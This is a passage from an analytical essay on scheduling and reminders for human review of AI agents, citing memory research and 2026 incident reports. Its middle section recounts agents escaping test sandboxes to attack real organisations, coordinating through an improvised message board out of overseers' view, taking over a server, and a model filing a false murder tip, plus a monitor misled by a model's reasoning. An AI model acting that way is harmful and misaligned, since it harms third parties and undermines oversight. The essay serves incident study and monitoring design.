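The European code uses both time-based and event-based cues. A developer must assess its framework every 12 months, or earlier if there is reason to think that the framework or the developer's adherence to it is no longer adequate. The event-based cue allows a prompt review after a sudden change, and the 12-month deadline limits how long a change can go unreviewed if nobody notices it.

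An example with invented numbers shows how much the combination could help. Suppose the claims agent undergoes four important changes a year at random times. The engineer recognises 70% of them and reviews the agent the same day. She also never misses the dated review every three months.

| Rule | Reviews per year | Average wait before a change gets a review | Longest possible wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
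| Dates only | 4 | 46 days | 3 months |
| Events only | 2.8 | 39 days | No limit |
| Both, with fixed dates | 6.8 | 11 days | 3 months |
| Both, with the three months restarting after every review | 5.6 | 12 days | 3 months |

In the events-only row, a change she overlooks waits until she recognises a later one, which takes more than four months on average. If she recognises only 30% of changes, the average wait under the events-only rule rises from 39 days to about seven months. With both cues and fixed dates, it rises only from 11 days to 29. Nobody has measured how well reviewers recognise such changes, so I think this smaller increase is the best argument for adding a date.

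This adds between one and a half and three reviews a year compared with using dates alone. The engineer can manage that if each review takes her a day, but perhaps not if she looks after ten agents. Reviewing too often can also make reviews less thorough, as Anthropic concluded from the 2024 evaluations.

Restarting the three-month countdown after every review saves about one review a year and hardly lengthens the average wait. But the due date then keeps moving, so the engineer can't tie the review to the first Monday of the quarter or build a habit around it. A review prompted by a change may also cover only that change. For instance, Anthropic's analysis of a single model doesn't replace the next risk report. I would keep the fixed date unless the engineer has just reviewed the whole agent.

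Under the European code, a developer also needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and it can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed. But someone has to establish that nothing has changed. The engineer would need a list of changes from the system that installs them, because relying on her memory would bring back the original problem. Since the claims themselves can also change, I would shorten the dated review in a quiet quarter instead of skipping it.

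The company also has to decide how large a change should trigger a full review. If every adjustment to the agent's instructions triggered one, the engineer might face several reviews a week and start approving changes unread. Under the code, developers run lighter tests, which can be automated, at set points and do a fuller assessment if the results call for one. The company could rerun the agent on a hundred old claims after each small change and ask the engineer to look only if the agent settles any of them differently.

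## Log audits at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found evidence in their records that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Most of the break-ins happened during tests in which the companies had deliberately switched off some safeguards. The companies' logs are far larger than an insurer's, but their reports give enough dates to show how long the evidence existed before anyone understood it.

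In the table, "recognition" means someone responsible understood what had happened. "Not given" means neither the companies' reports nor the press coverage described below gives a date.

| Case | Action | First record | First human look | Recognition | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: an early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems | January | During the run, in its transcript | Not given | August | 9 September |
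| Anthropic: three Claude models break into three organisations | April onwards | During the runs, in their transcripts | 23 July at the latest | 24 July | Organisations from 27 July, public 30 July |
| OpenAI: agents leave one another messages and reach the internet | From 12 May | 12 May, the first message | About 26 May | After 6 July, exact date not given | Public by 26 August |
| OpenAI: agents take control of an internal server | From 26 June | 27 June, an alert | Soon after the alert | 5 July | Server's developer 6 July, public by 26 August |
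| OpenAI: agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Not given | 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face 20 July, public 21 July |
| OpenAI: agents post on a German wiki | Earlier in 2026, exact dates not given | The posts themselves | Not given | Weeks before disclosure, exact date not given | 5 September |
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 18 July, in test logs and police records | Not given | 28 September | Police 7 or 8 October, public 9 October |

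These are only some of the cases. OpenAI had published 19 by 16 October, according to Fortune. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) mentions OpenAI agents that broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government. Information Age reports that one agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't hear of it until September. It is unclear from these dates whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it.

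### How Anthropic found its break-ins

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July, they had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs.

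In each incident, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, so Claude attacked real organisations. In the worst case, it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the attack.

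The earliest of these incidents dated from April, yet the search took only two days. The records existed and Anthropic could search them, but nobody had a reason to until July. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. For a 50% chance, Anthropic would have had to sample about 11% of the runs, and the review would still have had to detect the incident.

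Reviewers may have found it hard to recognise that a target was real, because attacks are expected in a test of hacking ability. Someone reading the transcript to find out whether Claude retrieved the hidden text doesn't need to check whether the target is real, so a real target is a nonfocal cue. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Each run also contained between 10 and 34 hours of work.

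The July search missed the January incident, the earliest of the four, because it covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had wrongly believed that Claude could not have done so in another set of runs. Staff found the transcripts of those runs, including the January incident, in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

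Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years, so human audits alone could not realistically cover logs of this size, even if reviewers remembered to do every audit.

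### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The wider search had finished by 9 September, but Anthropic didn't discover the false tip until 28 September. Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted it while making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page didn't describe a suspect.

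Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip went into police records and its notification email went to spam. Homicide detectives never received the tip. So for 72 days, two organisations each had a record of it without knowing about it. Police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

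Anthropic's earlier searches could have missed the tip for several reasons. The July search covered only cybersecurity tests. A further check in August covered unreleased models and looked for escapes from test environments and faults in how staff had set those environments up. The scan of 481 million transcripts included many other kinds of test, but Anthropic reported only whether it had found anything as severe as the break-ins, and it considers the tip much less severe. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Claude reviewed the transcript and rated it as minor or the scan didn't include it.

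The model's instructions may also have made the tip harder to spot. They banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but they didn't ban all form submissions. The model left the tip form's name and contact fields empty. A reviewer who checked the transcript against that list could have concluded that the model had complied, unless the reviewer considered how a false murder tip might affect an investigation.

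Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that the October findings came from a review of model activity that began in July. Anthropic therefore seems to have discovered the tip because it kept extending a search that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) presents the tip alongside three other kinds of behaviour, such as running commands on someone else's server and accessing data without paying the fee, and describes the real-world impact of all four as minimal.

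Most of the delay came before the tip was discovered. The police say they first heard from Anthropic on 7 October, nine days after the discovery. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. Bot Mutiny recounts that TechCrunch reported a notice on the 7th and a meeting on the 8th, so both dates could be right. The public learned of the tip on 9 October, 83 days after the model sent it.

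### Alerts that OpenAI investigated

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble several times before the break-in at Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the events back to May. Agents in training had access to an internal server meant to supply software packages. On 12 May, one of them left a message there asking other agents for a file it couldn't obtain. Others found the message and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

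On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about unusual traffic. Staff on call linked it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity made the server unavailable. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline that day and tightened access, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

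On 8 July agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

The decision on 27 June may have seemed sensible at the time. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, so traffic that looked like an attack was normal. On 5 July, investigators found a serious problem and dealt with it, but only as a security hole in one server. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know at that time about the message board or what the agents' communication meant.

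That is the most puzzling part of the account, because one team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had identified it in June. People in the company had the information for nearly six weeks, but it did not reach those who needed it. Both alerts came on weekends, the second during the Independence Day holiday, so a handover between shifts may have gone wrong, though this is only a guess based on the dates.

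The delay may have let later agents learn to communicate through message boards during training. According to OpenAI, the agents that built a new board on 8 July had trained while the first one existed. If they did learn this in training, a stronger response in May might have prevented some of what followed. Axios put these early signs in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

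Unlike in the earlier cases, people at OpenAI knew about the wiki incident, but the company didn't tell the public. Its agents had written to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts and reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. By then, unnamed employees had known about it for weeks (Nolan, Fortune, 2026).

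### Whether somebody forgot to check

A person can forget a check only if they meant to do it. Neither company describes a review that was due on a certain day and that nobody carried out, so their accounts don't show that forgetting caused these delays, even the 72 days before anyone found the false tip.

The better explanation for Anthropic's break-ins is that no adequate check was due. Anthropic says its work on monitoring agents had left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Similarly, nobody had scheduled the right maintenance for the pump part at the V.C. Summer nuclear plant. The same explanation probably applies to the false tip, though Anthropic hasn't said what review that test was supposed to receive.

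Reviewers also can't respond to an alert if the monitor that would send it isn't running. Anthropic built its real-time monitor for escapes from test environments only after the July discoveries. OpenAI ran its test without the safeguards in its public products, which it says would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe.

OpenAI's early warnings fit a third explanation, that people examined the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. The advice not to stop the test was also a deliberate decision, and a reminder to look at the alert would not have helped because staff had already looked at it. Slow disclosure explains much less, accounting for the weeks when employees knew about the wiki but for only nine or ten of the days before the police heard about the tip.

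Forgetting could still have played a part in some cases. Someone on the team that saw the message board in May may have meant to tell the security staff and then become busy, and the same could have happened after the June alert. It is equally possible that they reported it and nobody acted, or that they thought it unimportant. OpenAI does not give the reason in its account.

The companies don't mention forgetting, but this is only weak evidence that nobody forgot a check. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers look for faults in the system instead of in individuals. That encourages people to report problems, but the resulting reports are unlikely to include the fact that someone intended to read a log on Thursday and forgot. The report on the missed radiation calculation at Nine Mile Point did include such details.

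METR may be able to find out what people had planned to review and when, which the transcripts can't show. Its agreement with Anthropic covers the four break-ins and lets it question employees, who may share confidential information.

Almost every successful search seems to have started with an event rather than a scheduled date. Anthropic's first search followed another company's disclosure, and it found the January case because METR needed records. At OpenAI, an overloaded server led to the discovery on 5 July. This pattern may partly reflect what companies publish, since a routine audit that finds a small problem early rarely leads to a public report. In one such case that did become public, Anthropic noticed in February that a model in training was gaming its rewards, and undid three days of training.

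### Automated flags and human reviewers

Anthropic now checks cybersecurity tests while they run. If a model tries to escape from the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, an automated classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A reviewer who misses the alert learns about the attempt late, but the classifier has already stopped it. Anthropic asks outside partners to use similar monitoring when they test its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

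After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the original incidents. The new real-time monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A newer monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to wrongly treat the environment as simulated. These results probably overstate how well the monitors work, since Anthropic already knew what had happened when it built them. The tools it described in October also blocked every case in that month's report, but future incidents may differ from those cases.

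Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, the sets of tasks on which its models practise, and a person then decides whether each flag is correct. By spring 2026, flags were arriving faster than people could review them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them, and each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another training run. A forgotten review would therefore keep an environment out of use. The company is now also making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a flag.

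In the scan of 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed 9.2 million. If it had passed one in a thousand of those to a person, that person would have had 9,200 transcripts to check, or about nine months of full-time work at ten minutes each. A stricter threshold would reduce the load, but cases like the false tip would be among the first to be missed.

OpenAI's plan focuses more on what happens after an alert. The company is adding automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and improving its alerts, but it is also centralising its response to incidents. A central team could have connected the message board that one group saw in May with the traffic that other staff investigated in June, if both groups had reported them. In September OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. If the framework sets deadlines, employees who know about a case like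 the wiki will at least know by what date the company should disclose it.

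## What the cases predict for reviews of AI agents

In most of the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, nobody seems to have planned a review that they could then forget. The engineer who looks after the claims agent, however, plans to do a review every Friday. How well other people's forgetting predicts hers depends on how closely their situations match hers.

| Case | Interval | Calendar or schedule | Who is responsible | When lateness counts as failure | How often a check finds something | What produces the cue |
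| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter-string experiments | Minutes | None | One person | After seconds | Every cue is real | The experimenter's program or the clock |
| Household simulation | 3 to 10 minutes | None | One person | After 10 or 20 seconds | Every cue is real | The program, often in a room the person must open |
| Telephone and email studies | 2 to 7 days | An alarm, in one email group | One person | After 10 or 15 minutes | Does not apply | The person, an alarm or a text message |
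| Airline cockpits | Mostly minutes | Checklists | Two pilots | Often, because the flight moves on | Very rarely | The previous step, or a controller |
| Nuclear safety tests | 12 hours to the time between refuellings | A written schedule | A department | After a 25% grace period | Rarely | Planning staff |
| The engineer's weekly log | A week | A calendar, if she uses it | One person | Usually after days | Unknown, probably rarely | The engineer, unless someone has set a reminder |

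### Intervals and calendars

According to *Prospective memories in the wild*, the demands of laboratory tasks only partly match those of everyday life. One obvious mismatch is how long people have to remember what they intend to do. Leung, Chan and colleagues, in *The effect of time delay on young adults' prospective memory*, tested people after no delay, a day or a week. A week is long for a laboratory study, but for the engineer it is only the gap from one Friday to the next. Fakour Manavi and colleagues found that people usually do worse after longer intervals, so scores from five-minute tasks may overestimate how well she will remember. They may also underestimate it, because experimenters take away the calendar and colleagues she can rely on.

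Niedźwieńska, Wójcik and colleagues (2017), in *Rola trybu życia i typu zadania prospektywnego w realizacji indywidualnych zamiarów*, asked 50 students and working people to list their own intentions for the coming week, then asked a week later which they had carried out. Surprisingly, participants carried out intentions tied to a time more often than those tied to an event, and a second study with 43 students found the same. Wójcik, Neckar and Niedźwieńska (2022), in *Predictors of everyday prospective memory performance*, also report that the usual advantage of event-based intentions reverses in real life.

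Schnitzspahn and colleagues found the opposite when they, rather than the participants, chose the tasks. Young adults had to send a text when they saw a bus and post a card when they passed a post box. They did 82% of these tasks, compared with 56% of the texts due at an agreed time the next day and 69% of the phone calls due three days later. Older adults also did better with event-based tasks than with time-based ones.

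These results can be reconciled. Someone who ignores one bus will probably see another, but an agreed time comes only once. People also decide which of their own intentions to give a time, and may choose those they care about most or have written in a diary. The Friday review is more like an assigned task, because the company chose it.

In the same study, people used reminders for roughly a third to a half of the assigned timed tasks, but for only about an eighth of their own intentions. If the engineer is like them, the company should set an alarm for her rather than count on her to set one.

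### Lateness, rare problems and missing cues

Someone who acts a minute late in the household simulation has failed, but the engineer who misses Friday's log can still read it on Monday. Laboratory failure rates are therefore closer to the rate of late checks than to the rate of checks that are never done. A late check is as bad as a missed one when something expires in the meantime, such as the chance to stop a payment.

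Experiments are also a poor guide to checks that rarely find anything. In his 2010 review, Dismukes gives the example of pilots of light aircraft without a central warning system, who should occasionally check the oil pressure and temperature gauges because an abnormal reading can warn of engine failure. He found no experimental data on how well people keep up such checks, no theory of how they do it, and no standard for how often they should look. His own experience suggested that people find it difficult to keep them up, perhaps because readings that change attract more attention.

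For event-based reviews, the most important difference from the experiments is what produces the cue. In an experiment, the researcher ensures that the flower word or the red pen appears, so participants who respond to 95% of the cues have responded to 95% of the events that matter. An alert about the claims agent, however, appears only if a person or a program has first detected the problem.

An alert can prompt a check only if the system detects the problem, so the engineer could answer every alert within a minute and still not know that the agent has paid a garage twice.

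A company that replaces a weekly review with "review when something goes wrong" therefore relies on its detector as well as on people's memory. The company can measure how quickly people answer alerts, but that figure leaves out any problems the detector missed.

### Remembering as a team

Colleagues and shared records can make up for some of one person's forgetting. In *Interruption Management in the Intensive Care Unit* (2010), Grundgeiger, Sanderson and colleagues used a mobile eye tracker to study how nurses returned to interrupted work. They wanted to know why interruptions consistently disrupt memory in laboratories but relatively rarely lead to errors in hospitals.

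They explain this with distributed cognition, the idea that people, objects and records can solve a mental problem together. Suppose a doctor asks a nurse to give a drug in an hour. The nurse can put the equipment on the table as a reminder and tell a colleague about the drug before going on a break. Remembering the drug no longer depends on one person's memory. Psychologists call this distributed prospective memory.

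The nurses often avoided having to remember to return to a task by not leaving it. They kept working through 68% of distractions and finished the task before responding to another 6%. When they did stop, they kept hold of something from the task in about 19% of cases. They put out a reminder only three times, perhaps because interruptions often started too suddenly for them to do so.

The unit's electronic record also helped. It listed work in chronological order, including about three quarters of the interrupted tasks. Nurses had to sign each task when they had done it, or write a comment if they hadn't.

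In the study by Grundgeiger and colleagues, nurses temporarily forgot only five tasks. They returned to them after almost ten minutes on average, apparently because something in the room reminded them. All five tasks had been interrupted for a long time by something that took the nurse to a different place. The study covered only mornings in one unit with one nurse per patient, so other wards may do worse.

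Reviewing a log involves no equipment that the engineer could leave on a table as a reminder. A shared list could serve instead, with a due date and a named person for every check. Each entry would stay open until someone signed it or explained why they hadn't done the check. The explanation would also show whether they had skipped the check deliberately or forgotten it.

There is some evidence that showing people the state of each task helps. Dismukes describes a simulation in which people cooked five breakfast foods that all had to be ready at the same time. Older participants generally did worse than younger ones, but not when they had strong cues to the current state of each food.

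A list is particularly useful when work changes hands. *Prospective memory in the ICU* reports a simulation in which 24 intensive care nurses had to remember important tasks immediately after a handover. They remembered 64% of the tasks that had a conspicuous visual cue and 50% of those that didn't.

Teams that run computer networks and cloud services may find handovers especially hard. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) lists growing interruption from alerts and incident handovers among the pressures on these teams. It proposes that each level of autonomy for an AI agent should have its own tool limits and audit requirements. To guard against forgetting, those requirements would also need to name who does the audit and who takes over when that person is away.

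Adding people doesn't always add protection, as Dismukes found with second pilots. If two engineers share the Friday log, each may assume the other has read it. It would be safer to assign the log to one of them and alert the other only if the review is overdue.

### Six predictions

These predictions are inferences from cases of people doing other work. Each percentage is a rough judgement of the chance that a well-run study of people reviewing AI agents would support the prediction.

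1. Reviewers who have to remember a date unprompted will miss more reviews than those who receive a message where they already work. The telephone and email studies support this over several days, and the odds are about 90%. The difference in omissions will probably be smaller than the difference in lateness, because almost everyone in the telephone studies rang eventually. A large randomised comparison in which the message reduced neither would refute the prediction.

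2. When reviewers have a few days to act, they will deal with fewer warnings in time if the warnings appear only on a page they seldom open than if a calendar alarm tells them to open it. In the household simulation, people did better with times than with events they had to look for, even without an alarm. That is only one simulation, so the odds are about 75%. The prediction fails if reviewers without the alarm deal with just as many warnings before the deadline.

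3. Reviewers who dismiss an alert while busy will never return to at least one in ten of the problems unless something reminds them. Students in the red-screen experiments often forgot an action after an interruption lasting seconds. In experiments by Finstad (2006), breaks and changes of task both interfered with remembering, and people tended not to use a break to help themselves remember unless told to. The odds are about 75%, since a real alert matters more than a key press. A company could refute this by tracing its dismissed alerts and finding that people had returned to nearly all of them unprompted.

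4. Missed checks will come in clusters, around outages, holidays and changes of staff. Pilots forgot steps when something broke their routine, and the Nine Mile Point nuclear plant reported missed or late tests year after year. The odds are about 85%. If missed checks were spread across reviewers and weeks as evenly as chance would spread them, this would be wrong.

5. Where people review an agent only after an alert, a careful reading of logs that triggered no alert will turn up problems that needed attention. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its old transcripts are the clearest case. The odds are about 85% for agents with varied work and broad access, and lower for an agent that does one narrow job. Reading a large random sample of such logs and finding nothing would count strongly against the prediction.

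6. Without reminders, people will miss a larger share of quarterly decisions than of weekly reviews. The studies of longer intervals support this, but they stop at 28 days, and people may take a rare decision more seriously, so the odds are only about 65%. An equal or smaller share of missed quarterly decisions would refute it.

The prediction about seldom-opened pages needs testing most, because companies already put agents' results and warnings on such pages and the evidence against relying on them is limited.

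### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Some arithmetic shows how a dated check and an alert work together. Suppose a fault in the claims agent can start at any moment, and the engineer should read the log every T days. The next reading is due T/2 days after the fault starts, on average. If she forgets each reading with probability p, she will miss an average of p/(1 − p) readings before she does one, and each missed reading adds T days. The average time to discovery is therefore

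T/2 + T × p/(1 − p)

For a weekly reading that she forgets 22% of the time, this is 3.5 days plus about 2 days, or 5.5 days in all.

With an added alert that detects half of all faults as soon as they start, she discovers 47.5% of faults immediately if she acts on 95% of the alerts. The other 52.5% wait for a reading. If she acts on only 65% of the alerts, 67.5% of faults wait for a reading.

| Arrangement | Average time to discovery | Faults never found |
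| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly reading, 22% forgotten | 5.5 days | None |
| Weekly reading, 5% forgotten | 3.9 days | None |
| Weekly reading, 22% forgotten, plus an alert acted on 65% of the time | 3.7 days | None |
| Weekly reading, 22% forgotten, plus an alert acted on 95% of the time | 2.9 days | None |
| Alert alone, acted on 65% of the time | Immediate for the faults it reveals | 67.5% |
| Alert alone, acted on 95% of the time | Immediate for the faults it reveals | 52.5% |

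The inputs are illustrative. The forgetting rate of 22% and the response rates of 95% and 65% come from the two tests that Loft and colleagues gave people, each lasting less than an hour. The 5% and the assumption that the alert detects half of all faults are invented.

A better reminder for the weekly reading saves about as much time here as adding an alert that people often overlook. The alert is still worth having for faults that do a lot of damage in a day. But without the weekly reading, more than half of all faults would never be noticed.

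The calculation leaves out the chance that the engineer reads the log but overlooks the fault. If each reading had only an even chance of revealing it, the average delay without an alert would rise from 5.5 days to about 14. Even if she never forgot a reading, the average would be 10.5 days. A company that already reminds its reviewers may therefore gain more by helping them spot faults in the log than by improving its reminders.

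Omissions also cluster. If she still forgets 22% of readings overall, but has a 60% chance of missing the next one after a miss, the average without an alert rises to about 7.4 days. An outage could also make her miss both the alert and the reading, so the two together would protect her less than the table implies.

### Asking an AI agent to do the reminding

The company could ask another AI agent to remember the checks. *PM-Bench*, published in July 2026, gives some idea of how well that might work. At each of the 80 steps in its simulated week, an agent chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any postponed task is due. The agent must ask to see the time or any of ten other sources of information, including email and an appointment portal.

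The benchmark covers eight models, each with eight ways of organising the work. On their own, the models did 46% of the tasks that required checking the clock at the right step. With an automatic nudge every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking for information, they did 60%.

They did far worse when the cue was in another hidden source. The best result for a single agent was about 16%, again with the half-hourly nudges. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked the channel where an update to a library hold was announced. People had similar trouble with the household rooms, though the causes may be different.

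Agents that checked more often still missed tasks. One setup used three specialist agents to suggest what to check and a fourth to decide what to do. Across the eight models, it made 1,661 queries, compared with 106 for the single agents, but caught only 5% of the tasks that depended on hidden sources other than the clock.

The nudges also led to more mistakes. The models chose an action that wasn't due 199 times without nudges and 489 times with one every half hour. Keeping a running to-do list reduced this to 134. A reminder about the wrong check wastes only a minute of the engineer's time, but after a few weeks of such reminders she may start dismissing the agent's messages unread.

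No setup completed more than half of the tasks whose instructions had changed, or more than half of those it had learned about on an earlier day. That would be a problem when the engineer moves a review to the following week.

These results come from one fixed week, and the models go up to GPT-5.4, so newer ones may do much better. GPT-5.4 itself did better than most. Its highest score was 79%, on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and wrong actions. (The abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's result, but the tables show that this is the average of all eight models.)

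The benchmark also requires the agent to act at set times, which ordinary calendar software already does well because it doesn't depend on remembering to check the clock. The company could use a calendar program to schedule the Friday message and an agent to write it, for example by listing the largest payments and any recent changes to the claims agent's tools. If the agent fails, the message should still go out with a plain link to the log.

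The claims agent shouldn't be responsible for reminders about its own reviews, because a fault in the agent could also stop the reminders when the engineer most needs to review its work.

### A field experiment

A company with many agents could test whether delivered reminders reduce missed reviews, and it wouldn't have to build much to do so. It would randomly split its reviewers into two groups for twelve weeks. Both groups would have a weekly log audit in a shared calendar, due on Friday at four. One group would get no calendar notification for the audit, while the other would get a message at four with a link to the log.

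The main measure would be whether the reviewer had opened the log by Monday noon. The company should check this in access records rather than rely on a box the reviewer ticks. At noon, both groups' managers would be told about any unread logs, so that no agent went unwatched for weeks. The experiment should exclude any agent that can do serious harm.

This design measures late reviews better than missed ones, because the manager steps in before most reviews can be missed. For the least risky agents, the company could delay the manager's message until the following Friday and count how many logs were still unread.

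If the reminder cut the share of unread logs from 22% to 10%, about 40 reviewers in each group would probably be enough for a roughly 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that some reviewers are moderately more forgetful than others. If the true figures were 5% and 2%, each group would need about 160 reviewers, and several companies would have to pool their results.

Giving every reviewer six weeks with the message and six without could make the message look more useful than it is, although it would require fewer reviewers. Students who lost a reliable reminder without warning did worse than those who had never had one, and reviewers might also do worse after losing the message than if they had never had it.

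The company could plant test entries in the log to check whether reminded reviewers find more problems or only open the log more often. It should also ask reviewers why they missed a review, but treat the answers with caution, because most students in the simulation by Wilson and colleagues blamed interruptions that don't seem to have hurt their performance.

If there are enough reviewers, a third group could use an if-then plan instead of the message. *When We Forget to Remember*, from the Association for Psychological Science, lists such plans among the protections against forgetting.

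A test of dismissed alerts needs fewer people, because the company can randomise the alerts instead of the reviewers. Whenever a reviewer dismissed a low-risk alert, the software would randomly either remove it or leave a small marker on the screen until someone dealt with the problem. After a week, the company would count how many alerts in each group nobody had gone back to, then send the reviewers a list of them.
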